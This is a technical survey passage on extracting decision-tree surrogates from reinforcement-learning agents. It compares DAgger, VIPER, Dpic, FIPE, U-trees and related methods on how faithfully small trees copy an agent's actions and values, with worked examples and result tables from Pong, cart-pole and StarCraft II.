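The cliff example works because a surrogate's actions determine which states it reaches next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, explain how much this can add to the cost of an episode. Suppose an episode lasts T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the surrogate disagrees with the agent in a share ε of the states that the agent visits. One mistake may take the surrogate into states that the agent never visited, where the surrogate has had no training, and it may keep making mistakes until the episode ends. The extra cost can reach T²ε. With 100 steps and a disagreement rate of 1%, that is 100, the highest possible cost for an episode.

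Their remedy is dataset aggregation, or DAgger. The first surrogate learns from a recording of the agent. DAgger then runs that surrogate on the task and records the action the agent would have taken in every state the surrogate reaches. It adds these examples to the earlier ones, fits a new surrogate to the whole collection, and repeats. This requires access to the agent itself, because old recordings don't show what it would do in new states.

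If ε is now the error rate on the states the surrogate visits, the surrogate's total reward falls short of the agent's by at most uTε, where u is the most reward that a single wrong action can lose when the agent takes over afterwards. If the agent can always recover within a few steps, u is small. But in cart-pole, one wrong action can let the pole fall and lose all the remaining reward, so u grows with T and the bound is again quadratic in T. DAgger's training doesn't distinguish these cases, because it counts every disagreement equally.

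### How single mistakes add up to lost reward

Bastani and colleagues replaced the count of disagreements with regret, the reward lost by taking the surrogate's action for one step and then following the original agent. They showed that the regrets along the surrogate's path add up exactly to the reward it loses, even though mistakes compound. The proof transfers control from the agent to the surrogate one step at a time and sums the reward lost at each step.

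If the agent makes every decision, its expected return from the starting state s₀ is V(s₀). If the surrogate makes the first decision and the agent makes the rest, expected return falls by exactly the regret of that first decision, because Q(s,a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following the agent. If the surrogate also makes the second decision, expected return falls further by the regret of that decision in whatever state the surrogate has reached. After T such changes the surrogate makes every decision, and the T drops add up to the whole difference in expected return between the agent and the surrogate. This sum already includes compounding, since each regret is measured in a state that the surrogate's own earlier choices produced.

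### VIPER step by step

Regret is awkward to train a tree on. It depends on which wrong action the tree picks, whereas a standard tree-fitting program expects one correct answer for each example and, at most, a weight for how much that example matters. Bastani and colleagues therefore charge every disagreement in a state at the price of the worst action there:

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s,a)

They call DAgger with this weight Q-DAgger, and their version for decision trees VIPER, short for Verifiability via Iterative Policy Extraction. It works as follows:

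1. Run the current tree for several episodes and record the states it reaches. In the first round there is no tree yet, so the agent plays.
2. Label each state with the agent's action and add it to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a new training set from all the data, choosing each state with probability proportional to w(s).
4. Fit a tree that predicts the agent's action on this new set. VIPER uses CART, a standard algorithm that builds a tree one question at a time.
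5. Repeat, and at the end keep the tree that does best in validation.

The values (or log-probabilities, for an agent that has no values) affect only the third step. A state where one action would be disastrous appears many times in the training set, while a state where the choice of action matters little may not appear at all.

Bastani and colleagues prove a guarantee for Q-DAgger in which u no longer appears as a separate factor. The lost reward grows only linearly with T as long as the surrogate is accurate in the states where a mistake would lose a lot of reward. The proof needs a kind of training loss that decision trees don't have, so the method is a heuristic when VIPER uses it.

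### High agreement with no reward

Bastani and colleagues use a small example to show that regret and agreement can rank two policies in opposite orders. With their parameters set to T = 30 and α = 0.5, the example is a row of squares numbered from −9 to 9. The agent starts on square 0 and has 30 steps. Stepping down from square −8 leads to a reward of 30. Square 9, at the right end, gives a reward of 29.5, and square −9, at the left end, gives none. Choosing an action that isn't available on a square ends the episode without a reward.

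The agent walks left to square −8, steps down and earns 30. One surrogate always goes left, so it copies the agent until square −8, where it continues left instead of stepping down and earns 0. The other surrogate always goes right and earns 29.5.

The proof gives disagreement rates of 1/30 for the first surrogate and 29/30 for the second. The second figure is too high, because each surrogate makes only 10 moves and spends the other 20 steps in an end state, where it has no decisions to make. Counting only the moves narrows the gap, but the surrogate that earns no reward still has the higher agreement rate.

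| | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Moves that differ from the agent's | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Reward | 0 | 29.5 |
| Total regret | 30 | 0.5 |
| Total of VIPER's weights over the disagreements | 30 | 270 |

The left-going surrogate's only disagreement reduces the return by 30. Eight of the right-going surrogate's nine disagreements don't reduce it at all, because the agent could still turn round and collect the full prize in time. The other, the move from square 8 to square 9, reduces it by 0.5. Averaged over 30 steps, the regret is 1 for the left-going surrogate and about 0.017 for the right-going one.

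The last row of the table follows from the definitions but is not part of the theorem. On every square from −8 to 8, at least one action loses the prize, so w(s) is 30 on all of them. VIPER therefore weights these squares equally, as plain DAgger does, and its loss is lower for the surrogate that earns nothing. The theorem shows that regret is a better loss than agreement, but VIPER trains on an upper bound on regret, and using the bound can lose the whole advantage.

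### Pricing every mistake at the worst action

The delivery robot's junction has the same problem. The best action there has a value of 10.0 and taking the stairs has a value of −20, so w(s) is 30. A tree that picks corridor B loses 0.1 in value, one that waits loses 6, and one that takes the stairs loses 30, but VIPER gives all three errors a weight of 30.

Suppose the robot also passes through an open hall, where its four options are worth 9.0, 8.9, 8.8 and 8.5. The hall's w(s) is 0.5, so VIPER draws each recorded visit to the junction 60 times as often as each recorded visit to the hall. The extra weight helps if the tree might otherwise send the robot down the stairs. But if the tree already avoids the stairs and only confuses the two corridors, the extra weight is wasted on a mistake that loses 0.1, while the worst mistake in the hall loses 0.5. A small tree may then use one of its few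 questions to separate the corridors when using it in the hall would have reduced the loss more.

With only two actions, this problem doesn't arise, because the worst action is the only alternative and w(s) is exactly the regret of choosing it. With more actions, the obvious fix is to use the regret of the action actually chosen. Ross and Bagnell proposed this four years before VIPER, in a method called AggreVaTe. When the expert's estimate of future cost is available for every action, AggreVaTe looks for the policy whose choices have the lowest total cost over all the collected states. In a tree, each leaf would take the action with the lowest total regret over the states that reach it, with a regret of 0.1 for confusing the corridors and 30 for taking the stairs. *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion* proposes a method called Dpic, which also uses the advantages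 of individual actions.

Even with exact regret, each leaf would hold a single action and give no information about second choices. Some programs also list the proportion of each training action in a leaf, but if the agent takes corridor A in every state that reaches the leaf, corridor B and the stairs both get 0%.

The weighting also makes the tree a less reliable description of the agent in states that matter little for reward. If the agent has an odd habit in the hall, such as always keeping to one wall, VIPER gives almost no weight to copying it. That is sensible if the tree will be used as a controller, but someone inspecting the agent may well want to know about such habits, and the tree doesn't mark which leaves were trained on little data.

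### How much the weighting helps

The best evidence for VIPER comes from Atari Pong, where the actions are up, down and stay. The agent was a DQN with a perfect average score of 21, and the trees used positions and speeds instead of the screen image. Bastani and colleagues trained trees of depth 4 to 16 with VIPER and with unweighted DAgger, then found the smallest tree that reached each score.

| Score on Pong | VIPER | Unweighted DAgger |
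|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

When both trees score perfectly, the VIPER tree is about a tenth the size of the other. Checking how far a state can change before the tree switches actions also took less time, under 3 seconds per state compared with 36 to 40 seconds for the larger tree. Bastani and colleagues think its smaller size probably comes from accuracy in critical states, which is plausible because the paddle's position matters most when the ball arrives. They don't report how often either tree agreed with the agent.

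VIPER's advantage doesn't seem to carry over to other tasks. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) compared VIPER with an unweighted method similar to DAgger, averaging over 25 trials. On a cart-pole task with a maximum score of 500, VIPER scored 457 at depth 5 and 480 at depth 8, while the unweighted trees scored 446 and 476. On the moon lander, where higher is better, VIPER scored −200 and −169 at the same depths, and the unweighted trees scored −197 and −150. The two methods were nearly identical on five grid-world tasks. The paper also cites an earlier study that found no benefit from VIPER's sampling in small trees, and *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) repeats that conclusion.

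Cart-pole has only two actions, so the worst-action approximation can't be the reason there. More likely, the states don't differ enough in importance for the weights to matter, or the trees are too small to use them. Larger surrogates may do better. Saulières reports that MoËT, which combines several trees trained on different regions of the state space, beat VIPER on both agreement and reward. But in *MAVIPER*, Milani, Zhang and colleagues (2022) considered the difference too small to justify a harder-to-read structure.

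### When the agent's values mislead a weaker surrogate

Regret has another weakness, which would remain even if VIPER's action values were exact. Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent takes over after the action, but a deployed surrogate continues on its own. Ross and Bagnell give the example of two roads to the same goal, a short one along a narrow ridge and a long, safe one. An expert who can handle the ridge assigns the short road the better value. If no available surrogate can stay on the ridge, one trained on those values will still take it and eventually fall off, although it could have driven the long road safely.

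Vos and Verwer (2023) found something similar in practice in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*. They tested VIPER on a 12-by-12 frozen lake, which the agent must cross without falling into a hole, on ice where moves often go sideways. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an optimal one scores 1, VIPER's tree of depth 3 scored 0.19, while a tree of the same depth that they optimised directly for reward scored 0.68. Errors in the values can't explain the result, because they gave VIPER an optimal agent with exact values.

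The agent's route goes through the right-hand part of the lake. VIPER's tree used some of its eight leaves to copy the agent there, but the tree itself rarely reached that area and fell into holes on the left. VIPER keeps the data from every round, which probably contributes to this, because the first round's data comes entirely from the agent's own route.

Direct optimisation matched or beat VIPER on 11 of 13 small tasks, although it needs a complete model of the task. *SPOT* (2025) also favours optimising trees for reward instead of relying on a teacher. This is a strong argument for anyone who only needs a good small controller. However, a tree optimised this way isn't a surrogate, because it isn't fitted to the agent's choices and so provides evidence only about the task, not the agent.

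### Surrogates for a team

With several agents, how much harm a mistake does also depends on what the others do. Milani and colleagues adapted VIPER to teams in two ways. IVIPER trains one tree per agent and computes its weights as if the other agents still followed their original networks. MAVIPER averages the weight over the other agents' possible actions and grows the team's trees together. It also predicts what each finished tree will do, and drops training states where too few of the trees would choose correctly. It does this because one right action is often useless when the others are wrong.

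In one test, two defenders had to cover two targets against an adversary that didn't know which target was real. With trees of depth 4, MAVIPER's defenders had a success rate of 0.77 against a range of opponents, compared with 0.33 for IVIPER's. Each MAVIPER defender mostly used information about a different target, while both IVIPER defenders concentrated on the real one, which made it easier for the adversary to guess which it was. Removing either of MAVIPER's changes lowered performance.

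Milani and colleagues measured performance because they intended to deploy the trees in place of the networks. They point out that a tree can score above 100% of the network's performance, since the ratio compares results, not behaviour. Differences in behaviour are harder to rule out with MAVIPER because it drops states where the trees have trouble matching the networks.

### Earning the same return while behaving differently

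In VIPER's experiments on the simplified Pong game, the network and the 31-node tree both earned the maximum return of 250 in every test, but they behaved differently. The verifier found a losing case in which the paddle oscillates while the ball is near the edge of the screen, and it occurred only in the tree. Someone using the tree to look for faults in the network would therefore have found one that the network didn't have. Bastani and colleagues can't tell whether the network has losing cases of its own.

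As on the moon lander, how often a surrogate matches its agent may not predict how well it plays. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports a logistic regression on Ms. Pac-Man that matched its agent in 82.9% of states but played badly. On Road Runner, another Atari game, a tree outscored its agent despite matching it in only 54.7% of states.

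Liu, Chen and Tan (2023), in *Fidelity-Induced Interpretable Policy Extraction for Reinforcement Learning*, argue that methods such as VIPER generally pursue reward and end up explaining an agent that behaves differently from the original. The criticism is a little too strong, because VIPER fits its trees to the agent's actions, and a tree that always agreed with the agent would have no loss. But when the tree is too small to agree everywhere, VIPER is designed to give up agreement where disagreeing loses little reward, and its explanations become unreliable there.

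Their method, FIPE, subtracts a penalty for unfaithfulness from the return:

adjusted return = return − η × (π(a|s) − π′(a|s))²

Here π(a|s) and π′(a|s) are the probabilities that the agent and the surrogate give to the action, and η sets how much faithfulness counts. In each round, FIPE fits one surrogate to the old data and another to the new data, and keeps the one with the higher adjusted return. The penalty therefore affects which data and trees FIPE keeps, but not how it fits each tree. FIPE keeps at most ten surrogates and ranks them using short test games.

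Liu and colleagues tested FIPE on battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, with three or eight soldiers on each side. They also tried nearest neighbours and a support vector machine in place of the tree. Nearest neighbours copies the action from the most similar recorded states, while a support vector machine separates the actions with boundaries in the state space.

| | Agreement, 3 a side | Wins, 3 a side | Agreement, 8 a side | Wins, 8 a side |
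|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger tree | 71.7% | 77.2% | 76.7% | 22.8% |
| VIPER tree | 66.0% | 77.8% | 76.5% | 0.7% |
| FIPE tree | 89.3% | 87.7% | 79.1% | 24.0% |
| FIPE, nearest neighbours | 92.3% | 94.4% | 77.4% | 64.3% |
| FIPE, support vector machine | 90.3% | 86.2% | 76.9% | 78.8% |

In the smaller battle, VIPER's weighting lowered agreement by nearly six points compared with DAgger, with almost no gain in wins. FIPE's tree did much better on both measures, so in that case greater faithfulness did not mean worse performance.

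In the larger battle, agreement hardly varies, from 76.5% to 79.1%, but the win rate ranges from 0.7% to 78.8%. The VIPER tree and the support vector machine each differ from the agent in a little under a quarter of states, though presumably not the same ones. VIPER was meant to avoid mistakes in important states, yet it did worst. Liu and colleagues suspect that resampling discarded too many useful examples, leaving the tree unprepared for rare situations. FIPE's tree had the highest agreement but still lost three quarters of its games, so adding agreement to the objective didn't prevent the disagreements that matter.

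More recent work traces lost reward to individual disagreements. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) turns a PPO agent into an ordered list of if-then rules in the programming language Prolog. A bound on lost reward based only on the disagreement rate is nearly useless for long tasks. With rewards discounted by 1% per step, the bound already allows the largest possible loss when the rules and the agent disagree in 1% of the states the agent visits.

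Garrido-Merchán replaces this bound with a sum over the states where the agent and surrogate disagree. The sum reverses their roles in Bastani and colleagues' result by following the agent's path and using the surrogate's values to calculate how much better the agent's action would have been. Both sums give the same total, but they can assign the loss to different states. For the surrogate that always goes right along the row of squares, the missing 0.5 is at the right-hand end when calculated with the agent's values, because the surrogate takes the smaller prize there, and at square −8 when calculated with the surrogate's values, because the agent steps down to the larger prize there.

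On a task with a key, a locked door and 16,944 reachable states, Garrido-Merchán could compute everything exactly, and the new limit on how much reward the rules can lose was typically about 13,700 times tighter than the one from the disagreement rate. The new limit doesn't restrict how often the rules differ from the agent. A later stage of the method edits the rules and accepts an edit only if it raises the return. When the agent's training had been cut short, the edited rules beat the agent in all 15 runs, by 0.100 on average. Some of that margin may arise because the agent sampled its actions while the rules always chose the same action in a given state. But editing can also make the rules differ more from the agent, especially in states that the agent rarely visits.

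## What a small decision tree can hold

A decision tree gives the same answer for every state that reaches a given leaf, so a small tree can give only a few different answers. A tree that predicts the agent's actions can put two states in the same leaf without error if the agent takes the same action in both, but a tree that predicts action values can do so only if every action has the same value in both states.

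A decision tree that reproduces an agent's action values exactly needs at least as many leaves as the smallest tree that reproduces its actions exactly. Replacing the list of values in each leaf with the highest-valued action turns the value tree into an action tree of the same size. The smallest action tree is often far smaller, because much of the variation in the values doesn't affect which action is best.

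### How the value of a state crowds out the choice of action

Rearranging the definition of the advantage gives

Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a)

Only the advantage affects how actions rank in a state, because V(s) is the same for all of them. V can vary widely between states, while the advantages are often small, as on Atari.

For example, an agent might choose between going left and right. V is 10 or 100 depending on whether the goal is near, and the position of a puddle determines which action is better by 1.

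| Goal | Puddle | Value of left | Value of right | Agent picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far | On the right | 10 | 9 | Left |
| Far | On the left | 9 | 10 | Right |
| Near | On the right | 100 | 99 | Left |
| Near | On the left | 99 | 100 | Right |

Suppose the four states are equally common and the tree can split only once. A standard regression tree uses the split that most reduces the variance of its targets (their average squared distance from the mean). Splitting on the goal reduces the variance of each action's values by 2,025, while splitting on the puddle reduces it by 0.25, so the tree splits on the goal. One leaf predicts 9.5 for both actions and the other 99.5. Every prediction is within 0.5 of the agent's value, but the predictions don't rank left or right above the other in any state.

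A classification tree learns from the agent's actions and uses the split that best separates left from right. Splitting on the puddle separates them perfectly, while splitting on the goal doesn't separate them at all, so the tree needs only one split to agree with the agent everywhere. A regression tree that split on the puddle would also choose the correct action every time, with leaf values of 55 and 54, but its squared error would be 8,100 times as large as if it split on the goal.

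With two more splits, the regression tree would reproduce the whole table, but V usually has more than two levels. If V rises evenly from 10 to 100 as the goal gets nearer, halving a range of width w reduces the variance by w²/16, which is more than 0.25 when w is above 2. The tree therefore keeps halving the distance to the goal until it has 64 leaves, and only then makes its first split on the puddle. Until that split, it ranks no action above another in any state, whereas the classification tree still needs just one split.

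Subtracting the mean over the two actions in each state fixes this. The targets become 0.5 for the better action and −0.5 for the worse one, so splitting on the goal does not reduce the error and the regression tree splits on the puddle. It then picks the right action and shows that the gap between the two actions' values is 1. It no longer shows whether the agent expects 10 or 100, but a second tree with one split on the goal could supply that. Adding the two trees' outputs would reproduce all eight values with two splits, while a single tree needs three.

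### Dpic and its competitors

Li, Yu and colleagues compared several targets on the same tasks in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*. The targets included behaviour cloning, which fits a classification tree to the agent's actions, and fitted Q, which fits a regression tree to its values. They also tested an offline version of VIPER, which learns only from the agent's own episodes.

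Their own method, Dpic, minimises

loss = Σₛ −A(s,T(s))

where T(s) is the tree's action and the sum covers the states in the agent's recorded episodes. For an agent that always takes its best action, this is the total regret.

To grow the tree, Dpic adds up the cost of each action over the states in a node, then uses entropy to measure how evenly the cost is spread over the actions. Li and colleagues use this measure because choosing the split that most reduces total cost can leave the choice arbitrary. If going left has the lowest cost in the node and in both branches of every possible split, no split reduces the total. In the puddle example, each action has a total cost of 2 before any split. Dpic splits on the puddle, which gives one action a cost of 0 and the other a cost of 2, because splitting on the goal would leave the actions tied in both branches.

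A second version adds a fixed penalty α each time the tree disagrees with the agent:

loss = Σₛ ( −A(s,T(s)) + α × [1 if T(s) ≠ π(s), otherwise 0] )

Li and colleagues added the penalty because the plain version works only when the tree is large. They explain that the advantage loss requires a larger tree than behaviour cloning does to fit the same data.

The trees were limited to between 1 and 63 nodes. "Nodes" here must mean splits, since a tree with no splits always takes the same action and couldn't get the car up the hill in mountain car. The table gives average returns over ten runs, and higher is better. The agents scored 200 on cart-pole, −63.2 on mountain car and −102.0 on acrobot, where the task is to swing a two-part arm up to a target height.

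| Task | Nodes | Cloning | Fitted Q | Offline VIPER | Dpic | Dpic with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 1 | 70.4 | 9.5 | 28.9 | 14.8 | 56.7 |
| | 3 | 175.7 | 9.3 | 171.7 | 17.8 | 175.7 |
| | 7 | 167.8 | 12.1 | 181.2 | 112.5 | 194.0 |
| | 15 | 176.9 | 12.5 | 179.2 | 168.3 | 192.0 |
| | 31 | 190.0 | 26.4 | 168.6 | 199.2 | 194.7 |
| | 63 | 190.8 | 25.9 | 167.5 | 171.1 | 186.9 |
| Mountain car | 1 | −117.4 | −200.0 | −121.3 | −117.4 | −116.5 |
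| | 3 | −118.3 | −200.0 | −118.3 | −118.7 | −118.4 |
| | 7 | −107.7 | −200.0 | −110.0 | −105.8 | −105.3 |
| | 15 | −111.1 | −200.0 | −104.3 | −106.9 | −105.3 |
| | 31 | −105.5 | −200.0 | −105.5 | −106.0 | −100.0 |
| | 63 | −95.0 | −200.0 | −105.3 | −94.2 | −96.6 |
| Acrobot | 1 | −84.3 | −500.0 | −97.0 | −86.9 | −79.4 |
| | 3 | −85.7 | −500.0 | −92.6 | −83.5 | −82.5 |
| | 7 | −82.4 | −500.0 | −88.5 | −94.8 | −86.9 |
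| | 15 | −86.7 | −500.0 | −99.2 | −83.0 | −89.3 |
| | 31 | −93.6 | −500.0 | −98.5 | −90.0 | −82.5 |
| | 63 | −85.1 | −500.0 | −89.2 | −86.6 | −82.2 |

On cart-pole with three nodes, cloning scored 175.7 and plain Dpic scored 17.8. Dpic needed 15 nodes to come close to cloning's three-node score. The leaves of Dpic's trees contain only actions, so using values in the loss can require a larger tree even when the tree doesn't store them.

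With the penalty, Dpic beat cloning in 11 of the 18 rows and lost in six. That isn't a strong result, because Li and colleagues chose α from five candidates by their return, and cloning had no comparable setting to tune. Their Pong experiment, which compared Dpic combined with offline VIPER to standard VIPER, provides better evidence. The scores were similar, but the distribution of states the Dpic tree visited was much closer to the agent's, at a distance of 0.087 compared with 0.345 for standard VIPER.

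### Did fitted Q fail because of its target?

Fitted Q never scored above 26.4 out of 200 on cart-pole, and it got the lowest possible score at every tree size on the other two tasks. A tree with no preference between actions would score about the same. Pushing the cart the same way at every step drops the pole after nine or ten steps, about as long as the smaller fitted-Q trees lasted. Green and Sheppard report in *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning* that random pushing lasts longer, about 21 steps. The fitted-Q trees probably used their splits to fit V, as in the puddle example.

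But fitted Q did much better on two harder tasks, each with about 200 features. In a commercial fighting game it scored 181.8, against 187.7 for cloning, 194.2 for the agent and 44.3 for random play. In a driving simulator it scored 14.7, against 15.4 for cloning, 16.6 for the agent and 8.5 for random driving. Perhaps these trees were larger. The choice of action may also matter more in the fighting game, where a player taking damage can't fight back, so interrupting a combination of attacks wastes the advantage.

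The baseline was also weak. Li and colleagues designed a new splitting rule for Dpic but used standard software for fitted Q. They could easily have subtracted each state's mean before fitting the tree, which might have raised its scores. The floor scores are good evidence against fitting a small standard tree to raw values, but they don't show that a small tree can't hold useful information about the alternatives.

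### Trees that store values and still play well

Saulières describes two designs that copy action values, linear model U-trees and Q-BSP forests. Both use a separate tree for each action.

Liu, Schulte and colleagues (2018), in *Toward Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Linear Model U-Trees*, put a formula in each leaf instead of a single number. The formula multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, so the prediction can vary within a leaf. Training adjusts the weights first, and splits the leaf only if this doesn't reduce the error enough. In the puddle example, the value of going left is

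10 + 90 × (1 if the goal is near) − (1 if the puddle is on the left)

A similar formula gives the value of going right, so the U-tree could reproduce the whole table without any splits. Formulas don't always remove the need for splits, though. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) show in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* that the value function of a good mountain car policy has abrupt jumps as well as smooth regions.

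Liu and colleagues compared their trees with CART regression trees and with M5, an older method that can use constants or formulas in its leaves. The error in the table is the average absolute difference from the agent's values. The agents scored −126.4 on mountain car and 175.5 on cart-pole.

| Task | Surrogate | Error | Leaves | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car | CART | 0.284 | 1,772 | −157.2 |
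| | M5, constants | 0.265 | 780 | −200.0 |
| | M5, formulas | 0.183 | 240 | −178.7 |
| | U-tree | 0.467 | 621 | −154.6 |
| Cart-pole | CART | 16.0 | 55,531 | 100.5 |
| | M5, constants | 25.7 | 615 | 65.6 |
| | M5, formulas | 19.1 | 155 | 50.0 |
| | U-tree | 13.8 | 658 | 145.8 |

An ordinary regression tree fitted to raw values can score above the minimum on both tasks, but on cart-pole it took more than 55,000 leaves to reach 57% of the agent's score. On mountain car, the U-tree had the largest error in the table but also the best score. Liu and colleagues think this is because the training data covered the agent's whole learning period. CART and M5 fitted all of it equally, including many states from early, poor play, while the U-tree fitted the most recent data more closely.

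The formulas also make the leaves harder to read. In the video game Flappy Bird, the input is 6,400 pixels, so each leaf has 6,400 weights.

When Green and Sheppard retested U-trees with some changes to the training, the mismatch between value error and play was even clearer. They trained two agents on cart-pole, and both scored the maximum of 500. U-trees fitted to one agent scored between 54 and 75, while those fitted to the other scored between 15 and 19, no better than random. Pruning the lower-scoring trees reduced their typical error from 3.30 to 1.13 but also lowered their score from 19.4 to 15.2. On mountain car, U-trees with typical errors of 131 to 158 scored −200. U-trees fitted to another agent had errors about three times as large but scored around −154, close to that agent's −141.

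Green and Sheppard also measured how much random noise they could add to each agent's values before it played worse. For the cart-pole agents, the root-mean-square limit was about 0.26 for the one that was easier to copy and 0.14 for the other. The trees' typical errors were above 1, so they could easily choose the wrong action. The mountain car errors are harder to interpret. Each step gives a reward of −1, and later rewards are discounted by 1% per step, so no true value can be below −100. The errors were in the hundreds, so some of the values, either the agent's or the tree's, were far from any possible return.

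Q-BSP trees are the strongest evidence that a small tree can hold values. Jhunjhunwala introduced them in a University of Waterloo thesis, *Policy Extraction via Online Q-Value Distillation*. The numbers below come from *Improved Policy Extraction via Online Q-Value Distillation* (Jhunjhunwala, Lee and colleagues, 2020). Each split compares a weighted sum of two features with a threshold, so one split can cut diagonally where an ordinary tree would need several splits to approximate the same boundary. Each action has its own tree, and each leaf holds one number, the value of that action.

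| Task | Leaves | Average error | Score | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 45 | 2.22 | 200.0 | 194.9 |
| Mountain car | 68 | 0.46 | −141.7 | −130.3 |

These trees are far smaller than the U-trees and play better. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Jhunjhunwala and colleagues copied the U-tree results from the earlier paper, which used different agents. But a tree with 45 leaves is small regardless. The trees also relied on features similarly to the network. On cart-pole, the four features had the same order of importance for the tree, measured by shuffling one feature at a time, as for the network, measured by another method.

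Jhunjhunwala and colleagues found that trees chosen only for low value error had very small errors but earned poor rewards, the same problem that Rusu and colleagues had with squared error on Atari. Jhunjhunwala's team therefore changed how training selects trees. At each level, training generates several altered copies of a tree, scores them, and picks one at random, favouring those with higher scores. The new score combines accuracy with how well the copy, together with the trees for the other actions, preserves the agent's ranking. Since cart-pole has only two actions, the small tree there in effect learned from the agent's choices as well as its values.

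### Splitting only when the choice would improve

*Conservative Q-Improvement* (Roth, Topin and colleagues, 2019) trains a tree directly by reinforcement learning. The tree isn't a surrogate, because it has no agent to copy, but the same competition for splits arises. Earlier methods split a leaf when this would represent the values more accurately, whereas Conservative Q-Improvement splits a leaf only when it estimates that this will increase the policy's reward.

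For every possible split, the method estimates the value of the best action in each branch, weights it by how often the tree visits that branch, and compares the result with the value before the split. V cancels out in this comparison, so the method doesn't need to subtract it. In the puddle example, both actions are worth 54.5 before any split. Splitting on the goal gives branches worth 9.5 and 99.5, which still average 54.5, so there is no gain. Splitting on the puddle lets the tree take the better action in each branch, which raises the average to 55, a gain of 0.5.

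A split must also beat a threshold, which falls slowly during training and returns to its starting level after each split. This gives the leaves' estimates time to improve before the tree grows again.

Roth and colleagues compared this method with an earlier one that splits a leaf when its history of value changes seems to come from two different distributions. In the test task, a robot has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They tuned both methods and ran each ten times.

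| Method | Nodes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting on values | 194.2 | −75.7 |
| Conservative Q-Improvement, tuned for reward | 20.2 | −18.6 |
| Conservative Q-Improvement, tuned for size | 7 | −27.2 |

When Roth and colleagues made the value-splitting method produce trees of about 20 nodes, its average reward fell to around −103. The seven-node trees failed in one run and averaged −18.8 in the other nine. This is only one task, but tuning is unlikely to explain a tenfold difference in size.

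The smaller trees hold less information about value. Two states that call for the same action can stay in one leaf even if one state is worth 10 and the other 100, so the value in that leaf may be wrong for both. The method stores values in its leaves mainly to decide how to act and where to split.

### Storing average advantages

A tree can also store the average advantage of each action in every leaf. Since Q = V + A, each action's average value in a leaf is its average advantage plus the same average V, so the action with the highest average value also has the highest average advantage. Dpic would choose this action too, because its total regret is the lowest. With the same splits, a value tree, an advantage tree and a Dpic tree therefore choose the same actions. This doesn't hold when each action has its own tree, because the leaves then cover different states. Training on advantages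 changes which splits the tree makes and the numbers in its leaves.

With more than two actions, the targets depend on which baseline is subtracted from the values. At the delivery robot's junction, the four values average 0.975, so subtracting the mean gives corridor A, worth 10.0, a target of about 9.0. In the open hall, where all four values are close together, the best option gets a target of 0.2. The best option leads by 0.1 in both places, and the difference in targets comes almost entirely from the value of the stairs. Subtracting the highest value instead gives the best option a target of 0 in both places.

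Neither version ensures that the tree ranks nearly tied actions correctly. Suppose an action leads to a staircase in half the states, where its advantage is −30, and has an advantage of −0.5 in the other half. Separating the two halves reduces the variance of that action's target by about 218. If corridor A leads corridor B by 0.1 in half the states and trails it by 0.1 in the other half, separating these halves reduces the variance of each corridor's target by only 0.0025. A small advantage tree will therefore identify the stairs as dangerous long before it ranks the corridors correctly.

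A leaf's average can also hide a dangerous state. If the stairs have an advantage of −30 in one state of a leaf and −0.5 in the other 99, the leaf shows an average of about −0.8, which a reader would take for a minor mistake. Showing the lowest advantage beside the average would reveal the problem without adding any leaves.

### One tree for action, value and movement

In *TRIPLETREE*, Bewley and Lawry (2021) build a single tree that predicts the agent's action, the value of the state and how the state will change in the next step. They measure how much each possible split improves each prediction, divide each improvement by the predicted quantity's variation before any splits, and add the three results using weights the user chooses.

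Dividing by the initial variation stops V from dominating just because its numbers are large. In the puddle example, splitting on the goal removes all the variation in V, reducing its variance by 2,025, and splitting on the puddle removes all the variation in the action, reducing its variance by 0.25. With equal weights on V and the action and no weight on movement, the two splits are still tied.

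Bewley and Lawry tested this on a simulated road with a wall at each end, where a vehicle can accelerate in either direction. They computed optimal policies for four versions of the rewards and grew trees with up to 200 leaves. With equal weights, the tree eventually predicted actions almost as well as a tree trained only on actions, but it needed more leaves, and the gap was largest at around 50 to 100 leaves. Its value predictions remained noticeably worse than those of a tree trained only on value. Bewley and Lawry explain that value often varies a lot in regions where the action doesn't change, so a split that improves predictions of one may not improve predictions of the other. For this task they recommend a weight of 0.6 on value and 0.2 on each of the other two targets.

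The value in these leaves is an estimate of V, calculated from the rewards that followed each state in the recordings. The tree shows what the agent does and how well things usually go from there, but it has no values for the actions the agent didn't take. At the junction, it would show corridor A and 10.0, but nothing about corridor B or the stairs. Adding advantages as a target would provide that information, but it would also increase competition for splits.

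### What recent studies copy

Recent tree surrogates are mostly trained to copy the agent's actions. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) produced about 40,000 surrogates, including trees, linear models and small networks, all of which learned from the agent's actions. Some runs also used the agent's values, but only to weight the states, as VIPER does. This weighting gave the best average results on Atari, while unweighted DAgger did best on simulated robots.

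Kohler and colleagues measured a surrogate's size and the time it takes to compute an action, as proxies for how easily a person could read the surrogate or work out its choice by hand. Adding the values of the alternative actions to each leaf only makes a tree worse by these measures, because the tree gets larger and the extra information doesn't improve its score.

Like Qian and colleagues and Farooq and Iqbal, Ringer and Tokic (2026) fit classification trees to pairs of states and actions in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*. They start with trees of up to 1,024 leaves and then prune them. One of their pruning methods removes the least-visited nodes first and keeps a change only if the return stays high enough. On cart-pole, it cut a tree from eight leaves to six without lowering the score.

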